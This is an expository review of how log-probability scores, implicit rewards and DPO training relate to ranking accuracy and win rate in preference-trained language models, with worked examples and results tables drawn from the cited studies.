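Ordinary sampling doesn't divide by length or subtract an unconditional score. The mutual-information score is the log of the ratio P(y | x) / P(y), which isn't a probability because it can exceed 1. For the chosen answer above, it is e⁴⁰. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that turning such ratios into probabilities would require a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation.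 An implicit reward is also based on a ratio, so an answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a large implicit reward even though it is still too unlikely for users to see.

Corrected scores matter when software uses them to choose between candidate texts. Beam search, a decoding method that keeps the k best partial answers at every step, often uses a length-corrected sum. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) describes another use, in which a model produces many programs by ordinary sampling and the evaluator uses the score only to choose among them. The evaluator keeps the program with the highest average, because the raw sum typically favors shorter programs.

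So the raw sum is the only one of the four that describes how likely the model is to write the exact reference answer when sampled. Users, though, mostly want to know how often the model writes any answer with the right meaning.

### Several wordings of one meaning

Holtzman and colleagues call it surface form competition when several wordings of one meaning split its probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The obvious answer, a bathtub, isn't on the list, but any probability the model gives to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath".

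Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.60, "a bath" 0.20, "puddle" 0.02 and "whirlpool bath" 0.01. If the reference answer is "whirlpool bath" and the wrong option is "puddle", reference scoring picks "puddle", and the right option has a log-probability margin of −0.69. But at least 81 percent of the answers the model writes itself are right, because "bathtub" and "a bath" are also correct. Model C in the earlier table shows the same pattern, which can arise when a model prefers a different wording from the reference.

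A small change of wording can change the score a lot. When asked why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and the equally good explanation "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, which makes the second about 55 times less probable.

To remove the competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In the reversed version, the model scores the same words, "the bar closed", once after "It was 3 AM so" and once after "It was crowded so". Those words now scored nearly the same with "3 AM" as with "3:30 AM", at about −12. The raw sum, the average and the mutual-information score must also rank the options identically here, because the scored words are the same for every option.

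Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the raw sum does worse than mutual information. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Reversing the questions raised the raw sum's accuracy for four of the eight model sizes, left one unchanged and lowered three. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent, while mutual information had reached 89.2 percent on the original questions. The reversed sentences are probably less natural, as the researchers note, and that could hide a real gain.

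Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition cannot matter. Let M be the total probability of the listed options. The other wordings cannot share more than 1 − M between them, so the choice is safe whenever

1 − M < P(best option) − P(second-best option)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, all other answers share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of those answers were other words for a puddle, their combined probability with "puddle" would be 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

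Putting the options into the prompt is an easy way to raise M. On a broad exam benchmark, listing the options without the question raised M from about zero to 67 percent on average for six models from the GPT-3 era. Adding the question raised M by only 3 more points, but accuracy by about 12 points. With the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition could have changed at most 5 percent of the instruction-tuned models' choices.

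Less competition didn't always mean higher accuracy, though. Two of the base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate with the prompts that gave the options the least probability. The mutual-information score always helped when the prompt left the options out, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend it for base models and advise against it for instruction-tuned ones. They also found that an answer that fits many questions gets a lower score on each of them, because its unconditional probability is high.

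For whole replies the safety condition is useless, because M is far too small: about two in a billion in the worked pair.

### Implicit rewards and reworded answers

Wordings also compete during training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training two kinds of reward model, which are models that score answers by quality. Both started from the same language model and used the same pairs and training objective. One computed the implicit reward, while the other had its own output head, a set of weights that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number.

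Earlier studies had found that implicit rewards rank new answers less accurately. To explain this, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer. They assumed that the internal representations, written h, stay fixed. With a separate head, the change is proportional to

h(new answer) · [ h(chosen answer) − h(rejected answer) ]

An answer therefore gains probability if its representation is more similar to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Such representations are known to capture meaning, so a reworded version of the chosen answer should also gain probability.

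With the implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Raising the probability of "yes" at some point in a reply takes probability from other words that could appear there, such as "certainly". A training step can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit reward never exceeds 50 percent accuracy on tokens it hasn't trained on.

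They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers agreed, in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: never". After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then reworded the answers, using phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The models with a separate head still ranked 100 percent of the pairs correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2 percent correctly.

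This is a striking result from a very artificial test, with four fixed phrases on each side and 50 passes through 80 prompts. Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
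| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another collection | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The mathematics results fit the explanation well, since the implicit reward was nearly perfect on familiar pairs and close to guessing on another collection. The chat results are less clear. Rewording or translating the answers lowered the separate head's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4, though the implicit reward started from a lower level. Razin and colleagues argue that even the similar chat pairs amount to a change of wording, which would explain the low start. But the implicit reward did better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, so relying on tokens can't fully explain the results.

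Razin and colleagues also tested three other explanations. One is that raising the implicit reward of a good answer means making the model more likely to write it, so the ranking might suffer if writing good answers is harder than recognising them. To test this, they had a model with 1 billion parameters rank routes through small networks, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the separate head, even though the same model produced no correct routes when asked to write one for each network.

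The disagreement between ranking and writing here is about as large as it can get. If training merely doubles the tiny probability of every correct route, the implicit reward ranks all the pairs correctly, but correct routes can still be too rare to appear in what the model writes.

The remaining explanations for the gap are differences in how the two rewards are computed. The implicit reward uses the representations at every token, while the separate head uses only the last one, but giving the separate head all of them didn't close the gap. The implicit reward also subtracts the starting model's log-probability, and removing that term didn't close the gap either.

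### Near-identical pairs

People who rely on reference scoring can answer much of this by building better pairs. If the two answers have the same number of tokens, the raw sum and the average always agree on the order. If they are also identical except in one place, most of the log-probability cancels. Let the answers first differ at token j. The margin is then

log p(y⁺ⱼ | x, shared tokens) − log p(y⁻ⱼ | x, shared tokens) + the difference over all later tokens

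In the helium pair, the whole margin came from a single word. Neither tone nor length could affect it.

Matched answers can still use words that differ in how common they are, so the mutual-information score can still give a different order. Different wordings also still compete for probability, so "whirlpool bath" loses some to "bathtub" however similar the rest of the sentence is. Writing each pair in several wordings would at least show whether the result depends on one of them. Some differences in quality can't be tested with matched pairs. One explanation may be better because it includes a step that the other leaves out, and trimming it to the same length would remove the difference the evaluator wanted to test.

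Program code suits the method because one changed symbol can break a working program. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes 1,217 pairs of working and broken programs. A language model created the broken versions by inserting one error into a working solution, and those that still passed the tests were discarded.

Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, compared log-probabilities with judges on programming problems. Log-probability consistently separated the standard solutions from slightly altered versions, but the judges failed to tell them apart. On code that models had written, the judges did well, especially the larger ones, and log-probability did worse. Fedrushkov and colleagues conclude that log-probability reflects local consistency in the code, while judges detect whether a program does what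 the task asks.

Part of the first result may have a simpler explanation. Standard solutions to public problems have often circulated online, so a model may give them a high probability because they were in its training data. Altered versions would then get a lower probability even if the changes broke nothing. A control with harmless changes of the same size would help separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of errors.

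Wording also affects judges' verdicts. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that verdicts on code change with variable names, misleading comments and the order of the answers. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), every judge underestimated the correctness of human-written code, possibly because it looks less natural to a model than code from other models.

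Still, the weaker result on model-written code matters most for reference scoring, because an evaluator can choose near-identical reference answers but can't make a model write near-identical answers. Programs that a model writes for the same task differ in length, structure and naming at once, so the shared tokens no longer cancel out.

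## Ranking accuracy and win rate during preference training

In several experiments that measured both ranking accuracy and win rate during preference training, higher ranking accuracy on pairs like those in the training data did not mean a higher win rate, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions. Reference scoring and generate-and-grade seem like they should agree here, because successful preference training should raise both measures.

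### The DPO loss, term by term

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, is popular because it needs no separate reward model and no newly written answers. It works through a fixed set of pairs and adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss:

−log σ( β [log P_trained(y⁺ | x) − log P_start(y⁺ | x)] − β [log P_trained(y⁻ | x) − log P_start(y⁻ | x)] )

The two brackets, each multiplied by β, are the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the difference between the two rewards into a number between 0 and 1, which DPO treats as the probability that a rater would prefer the chosen answer. The loss is the negative log of this probability, so it is small when the probability is close to 1. With a small β, the log-probabilities have to move further from those of the starting model to reduce the loss by the same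 amount.

Before the first training step, the trained model and the starting model are identical. Both brackets are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, however well or badly the starting model ranks it. Regrouping the four log-probabilities shows why:

loss = −log σ( β [margin after training − margin before training] )

Only the change in the margin counts. Suppose β is 0.1 and, before training, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30.

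| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| Log-probability after training | −38 | −32 | −6 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51, and the implicit reward favours the chosen answer. The raw ranking is still wrong, because the rejected answer is about 400 times as probable as the chosen one, down from about 22,000 times before training. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* describes DPO as increasing the relative log-probability of preferred answers. Training did that here, but the log-probability margin between the chosen and rejected answers stayed below zero.

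### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy can therefore differ on the same pairs. Ranking accuracy uses only the trained model's probabilities. Reward accuracy counts the pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, meaning that training raised its log-probability more, or lowered it less, than that of the rejected answer. The pair in the table counts as correct for reward accuracy and wrong for ranking accuracy. The reverse would be true of a pair whose margin shrinks from 10 to 6.

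In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because users get answers sampled from the trained model, not from its ratio to the starting model. Reward accuracy is the right measure when someone uses the trained model and its starting model together to grade other answers, but it can be low even then. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO ranked 55.4 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0 percent for a dedicated reward model of the same size.

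Mixing the two statistics produces misleading comparisons. *AgenticGen* (2026), a paper on a system for producing video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.2 to 57.4 percent. The first figure comes from the starting model's sequence likelihoods and the second from the trained model's implicit rewards, so the raw ranking may have improved by more, by less or not at all. Using implicit rewards for both models would not help much, because a starting model compared with itself gives every answer an implicit reward of zero. Under the usual convention, which Razin and colleagues also follow, a tie counts as half correct, so the starting model would score exactly 50 percent even if its raw ranking were perfect.

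### How far the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues prove exactly when DPO corrects a pair. Let c be the log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the chosen one under the starting model. (This is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive c means that the starting model has the order wrong.) The trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

This follows because the margin reaches zero when it has risen by c, and a rise of c gives exactly that loss. For the pair in the table, c is 10 and βc is 1, so the loss has to fall to 0.31. If c is 30, the loss has to fall to 0.05.

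Correcting the order of a pair is harder than it may appear, because the update weakens as the pair's loss falls. The size of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(z), where z is the difference between the two implicit rewards. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training. For a pair with c = 30, it has fallen to 0.047 just before the order flips. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) identifies this as a flaw in DPO's design. The size of the update depends on how far the margin has moved since the start, not on whether the order is now right, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly can get a larger update than one it still ranks wrongly.

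Preference training practically cannot correct the model's ranking of some pairs. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen reply is a long paragraph of advice and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The starting model gives the short reply a log-probability 457.6 higher than the long one. With β at 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ to reverse that ranking. The measured loss on this pair rose from 0.69 to 3.05, which means training widened the gap in favour of the short reply.

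This example shows how much of the misranking comes from length. Chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and the hardest pairs in the training data were much longer than the easy ones. Low raw ranking accuracy is therefore only partial evidence that a model fails to recognise better answers.

### What released models score

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in released models and compared it with what perfect training would achieve. If raters' choices follow the model of preference that DPO assumes, the best possible training on a pair gives

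ideal margin = starting margin + (1/β) log( α / (1 − α) )

where α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. If three raters in four prefer it and β is 0.1, the second term is 11. That is enough to correct a starting margin of −10, but a margin of −30 stays negative. If β is 1, the term is only 1.1 and neither pair flips. Even perfect training can leave the ranking wrong when the starting model is badly mistaken or the raters are divided.

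The researchers applied this formula to a set of pairs that four people had each rated, using five values of β from 0.01 to 10. The figures for perfect training are the medians over those values, and all figures are percentages.

| Released model | Raw ranking accuracy | With perfect training | Length-normalised ranking accuracy | With perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
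| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

The ideal figures are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, the formula would give an infinite margin, so the researchers set the share of dissenters to 0.001 instead of zero. At a β of 0.1, this adds 69 to the margin. Four matching votes are weak evidence that only one person in a thousand would disagree, and if the true share were one in ten, the formula would add 22. Still, only a very large correction would bring the ideal figures down to the measured accuracies.

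DPO barely changed the models' ranking accuracy, and this comparison with the starting models doesn't depend on the formula. On the same pairs, Zephyr's raw ranking accuracy was 41.5 percent before DPO and 42.1 percent after. With length normalisation, it was 54.5 percent before and 54.3 percent after. Tulu 2 changed by 0.2 points on each measure. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored 40.2 percent on the raw measure.

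However, ranking accuracy depends heavily on which answer pairs are used to measure it. On a collection of machine-generated answers, Zephyr had a length-normalised accuracy of 95.1 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for its starting model and 81.5 percent for GPT-2. On this collection too, accuracy was already high before preference training began.

Chen and colleagues ran DPO three times each on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using a public set of conversations that crowd workers had labelled for helpfulness. They sorted a sample of 1,000 training pairs by whether the starting model and the current model ranked them correctly. The loss kept falling, mainly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly. If slightly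 more than half of the pairs start out wrong, as was typical for this dataset on the raw measure, correcting a tenth of them adds about five points to ranking accuracy, minus any pairs the model newly gets wrong. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only when training continued far beyond that point, after the model had begun to overfit. Poor generalisation to new pairs doesn't explain the failure to correct more of them, because the sample came from the training set.

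### Ranking accuracy and win rate in one training run

None of this measures how well the trained models write. To test that, Chen and colleagues had a trained Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, write 500 responses to prompts from the training data. GPT-4 then compared them with the starting model's responses, using AlpacaEval's automatic grader. The researchers made this comparison in two settings.

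In the first experiment, they saved the model at several points during one pass of ordinary DPO training and measured ranking accuracy, win rate and how far the weights had moved from their starting values. While the weights were still close to those values, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that stage, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the problem.

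In the second setting, the researchers changed how strongly the starting model influences the loss, by multiplying its margin by a factor γ:

loss = −log σ( β [margin after training − γ × margin before training] )

With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With γ = 0 the loss depends only on whether the trained model ranks the two answers correctly and by how much, not on the starting model. For the worked pair, with margins of −10 and −6, the loss after training is 1.04, which correctly reflects that the model still ranks the pair wrongly. With γ = 2 the loss is 0.22, so the pair looks well learned and gets little further training. Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2, for five passes through the data, and took the best model for each value. When γ was at least 1.25, giving the starting model a strong influence, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction.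 At lower values, the models moved further from the starting model, and ranking accuracy rose as win rate fell.

The researchers speculate that pushing the margin too hard damages the general writing ability a model acquired before preference training. This is consistent with how DPO trains on fixed pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of a good answer that is missing from the training pairs. All answers share the same network weights, so training on one pair does shift the probabilities of others, but nothing in the loss directs that shift towards good answers. While the model is still close to its starting point, the shifts are small, and most of what it writes is close to what it wrote before.

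The evidence for the turning point is more limited than the evidence for the low ranking accuracies, since it comes from curves for one small model and one dataset. With 500 graded responses, a win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so a small difference between neighbouring points on a curve could be noise. A single model judged the responses, so its biases could also affect the win rates.

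### Fixed answers and fresh answers

Preference training on fixed pairs often gives worse models than training in which the model keeps writing new answers that are then graded. One possible reason is that a model trained on fixed pairs is poor at telling good answers from bad ones. If so, a model that is better at this should also write better answers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in a larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, reported in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four tasks: summarising posts, giving helpful replies, avoiding harmful ones and answering prompts from a public chat arena.

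For each task, the researchers first trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human-labelled pairs. This model then relabelled all the pairs, and its labels served as the simulated truth. One group of models, with 770 million parameters each, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the other group, the researchers used the same pairs to train a second, smaller preference model. Each model in this group wrote two answers to each prompt during training, and the smaller preference model picked the better one. Both groups used the same loss and drew on the same original labels, so the main difference was where the answers came from. The large preference model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed competitor.

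On all four tasks, the models trained on fresh answers had higher peak win rates than those trained on fixed answers, and higher win rates at the same distance from the starting model. But they were worse at classifying the original pairs. Their accuracy stayed slightly below 50 percent, while the models trained on fixed answers reached 60 to 70 percent. Among the models trained on fixed answers, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between classification accuracy and win rate.

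The design partly explains the difference between the groups. A model that trains on its own answers never sees the original pairs, and each time it learns to separate one batch of answers, it starts writing different ones, so it shouldn't be expected to excel on a fixed test. The lack of correlation within the fixed-answer group is harder to explain, because those models trained on the exact pairs used in the test. Neither group could rank pairs of its own answers significantly better than chance.

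Tang and colleagues classified by implicit reward, so they measured reward accuracy, whereas Chen and colleagues measured raw ranking accuracy. Neither study replicates the other, but together they suggest that both statistics can fail to track the win rate. Tang and colleagues also used a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which pushes the change in the margin towards a fixed target, while widening the margin further always lowers the DPO loss.

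Other experiments in the same study help explain why distance from the starting model matters. The researchers shuffled all the answers from a fresh-answer run and used them as a fixed training set. Models then saw the same range of answers, but results hardly improved except on the chat arena task. Of the fixed sets tested, those with at least one answer per pair from the starting model worked best. A pair seems most useful when it contains an answer the model might currently write, and a fixed pair becomes less likely to contain one as training changes the model.

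Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for DPO itself in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, with seven values of β for each. For DPO, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4. The loss didn't predict the win rate well either.

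With IPO, the two measures had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were better at both classifying and writing. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. The measures may therefore agree when someone compares a small model with a large one, but using one of them to choose between versions of the same model may be misleading.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate first rose and then fell as models moved away from the starting model. They measured this distance by KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over answers the trained model writes. In runs that allowed a large divergence, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data.

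### Evidence from newer models

All the training experiments described so far used models that were small or old even in 2024. Two later studies with stronger models found much closer agreement.

Deng and colleagues compared several forms of preference training on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. SimPO, an alternative to DPO, leaves the starting model out of the loss. It compares the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and sets a fixed target for the difference. The researchers' own method, AMaPO, adjusts that target for each pair so that misranked pairs get stronger updates. The ranking accuracies below come from RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences between answers. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. All figures are percentages for models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves before preference training.

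| Method | Llama 3 8B, ranking accuracy | Llama 3 8B, win rate | Mistral 7B, ranking accuracy | Mistral 7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.6 | 18.2 | 55.8 | 15.1 |
| SimPO | 56.9 | 22.0 | 56.5 | 21.5 |
| α-DPO | 58.2 | 21.7 | 58.4 | 17.2 |
| AMaPO | 58.6 | 26.4 | 58.1 | 24.3 |

DPO has the lowest ranking accuracy and the lowest win rate on both models. The order of the other three methods is less consistent. On Mistral 7B, α-DPO has the highest ranking accuracy, but its win rate is 7 points below AMaPO's and 4 below SimPO's. Deng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with AMaPO at different values of β, which in their method controls the strength of the target. As β increased, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, peaked at a β of around 3 and then fell.

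DPO has a weakness that the averages don't show. Mistral 7B trained with DPO ranked 89.8 percent of pairs correctly when the better answer also had the better style, but only 18.7 percent when the better answer had the worse style, which is far worse than guessing. The same model would have looked excellent if it had been tested only on pairs where the better answer also had the better style.

Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by raw probability, but then treat the sign of a length-normalised difference as equivalent. The two measures are guaranteed to agree only when both answers have the same number of tokens, which whole replies rarely do. SimPO and AMaPO train on length-normalised scores, so a length-normalised test would suit them better than it suits DPO.

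The more recent of the two studies, by Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, used rankings of five answers instead of pairs. Instruction-tuned models wrote the answers, a reward model put them in order, and the researchers kept only prompts for which the differences were clear. They trained base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and scored the fixed answers by average log-probability per token. GPT-4.1 mini then compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of its own base model. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the results in percent were:

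| Method | Pairs in the right order | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.6 | – |
| Mallows-RCPO | 51.9 | 58.8 |
| PL-DPO (DPO extended to rankings) | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| New method, total variation version | 55.4 | 81.2 |
| New method, reverse KL version | 56.6 | 70.1 |

The two new versions score higher than the two older methods on both measures, but the new version with the better ranking accuracy has a win rate 11 points lower than the other. The two older methods also swap places between the measures, though the differences between them are small enough to be noise. An evaluator using ranking accuracy alone would have been right to choose the new method over the older ones, but would have picked the weaker version of it.

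Haldar and colleagues also prove a result that resembles the formula for perfect training. At the optimum of their loss, the trained model orders two neighbouring answers correctly if

β ≤ Δ / b

Here b is the starting model's log-ratio in favour of the worse answer, and Δ measures how strongly the training data favour the better one. For a pair with b = 10 and β = 0.1, Δ has to be at least 1. In theory, a small enough β can therefore correct any finite mistake if Δ is positive. But a small β also lets the model move further from its starting point, and in the 2024 experiments the win rate fell when the model had moved further. A β small enough to correct the ranking may therefore make the model's writing worse.

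The newer results look much better for ranking accuracy, possibly because they mostly compare finished models trained by different methods, while Chen and colleagues followed one model through a training run. A better method can improve both ranking accuracy and win rate, just as a larger model does, even if the two measures diverge late in training. Length normalisation probably also helps. Dropping the starting model from the loss can't explain the difference by itself, because SimPO does this successfully, while the experiments with a low γ did nearly the same and lost win rate. None of these studies varies one factor at a time on a recent model, so the reasons for the difference remain uncertain.

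### Win rate as the basic quantity

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) go further, arguing on theoretical grounds that ranking accuracy does not measure the goal at all. In *Preference learning made easy*, they set two conditions that an evaluation must meet to make sense when the only information about quality is which of two answers people prefer.

Under the first requirement, if a model always gives one answer to a prompt and its competitor always gives another, the model's score must rise with the probability that people prefer its answer. Under the second, a model's score must be the average of the scores for its different ways of answering, weighted by how often it uses each. For example, if a model answers one way 60 percent of the time and another way 40 percent of the time, those percentages are the weights. The same rule must hold for mixtures of prompts and of competitors.

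They prove that only one family of scores satisfies both conditions:

average of h( P(y preferred to y₀ | x) ) over prompts x, the model's answers y and the competitor's answers y₀

where h is any strictly increasing function. With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy does not meet the second condition. The earlier mixture of 1 percent excellent answers and 99 percent noise had the same ranking accuracy as the excellent model alone. If the excellent model wins 60 percent of its comparisons and noise never wins, the mixture's win rate is 0.6 percent. Reward accuracy also fails the condition, because the test pairs may contain answers that the model almost never writes.

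The proof applies only to evaluations based on preferences alone. An evaluator who cares about factual accuracy has other information and may reasonably use another score. A win rate also depends on the competitor and the judge, and the theorem doesn't correct for a judge's bias.

Zhang and Ranganath use the same framework to show why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. First, DPO trains on fixed pairs, so a model can improve on them while moving probability to worse answers outside them. Second, even if the model trains on its own fresh answers, DPO's loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict raters' choices, which isn't a form of win rate.

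Training directly for win rate worked less well than the theory predicts. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets, treating a preference model's judgments as the true preferences. On one dataset, the standard approach of learning a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning gave win rates between 55 and 70 percent against the starting model, depending on β. When they replaced the learned reward with the true preferences, the win rates were only 42 to 55 percent. Since better information about preferences didn't help, they concluded that the main obstacle is the difficulty of the optimisation. Across all the variants, a lower training loss went with a higher win rate, unlike the DPO loss in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

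Zhang and Ranganath recommend that people who train with DPO choose among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss. Grading every version takes more work than scoring fixed pairs, so developers also look for warning signs that are easier to check. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes 16 DPO configurations for models that use software tools, evaluated on complete customer-service tasks. One configuration overfitted, and its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. Whether the chosen answers' implicit reward had stayed positive was a better guide to which versions to keep than the margin or the accuracy. A positive reward meant that those answers were still at least as probable as before training.

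## When the margin grows and the written answers get worse

The DPO loss can fall even if both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one loses more. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs of conversational replies:

| Pass through the data | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
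| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The margin grew elevenfold while the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 61 nats on average, which makes a typical one about 3 × 10²⁶ times less probable. This run made a thousand passes over the training data, far more than is normal, but the same pattern also appears in runs of a single pass.

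Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, an earlier paper by the lead author of the work on implicit rewards, named this likelihood displacement. It occurs when the loss has fallen and

average of log P_after(y⁺ | x) < average of log P_before(y⁺ | x)

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the pair loses must go to other answers. This displacement is benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

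A long reference answer has almost no probability even before training. A drop in that probability matters because the same training probably also makes many similar answers less likely, and together these can make up much of what the model writes. With one-word answers, we can see directly where the probability goes.

### One prompt and two words

In each prompt, Razin and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was something it would say. They first trained each model briefly to reply with suitable single words. Then they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of words, and repeated this for ten prompts. They excluded runs in which the loss rose at any step, and the probabilities below are averages over the rest.

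| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
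| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space, but they are separate tokens. When Llama-3-8B moves its probability from "Yes" to " yes", the reference answer's score drops sharply, though a user would not notice the difference. When the two words in the pair had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

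The falls in the table are from a high point to a later low point, not from the start of training to the end. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" gained 0.87 in the first five steps. After 100 steps it had lost most of that gain but was still 0.18 above its starting value.

The rise of "Yes" in the No over Never runs was temporary too. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, " no" and " No" had together gained 0.99, which left almost no probability for "Yes", so someone who tested only the final model would have missed the harmful phase.

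The initial supervised training also seems to matter. Without it, only Gemma-2B moved probability to words with a different meaning. Using IPO instead of DPO didn't remove the problem. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" was again among the words that gained probability.

### Why similar answers lose probability together

Let h again stand for the model's internal representation, here of the prompt alone. This list of numbers is also called the hidden vector. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector, W_z. The token's score is the product W_z · h, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. Tokens with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions.

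Training on a pair of one-token answers moves h in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻. The log-probability of any other token z then changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_y⁺ − W_y⁻)

plus a term that is the same for every token. So the biggest gain goes to the token whose vector is best aligned with the difference between the two answers, and that token need not resemble the chosen answer.

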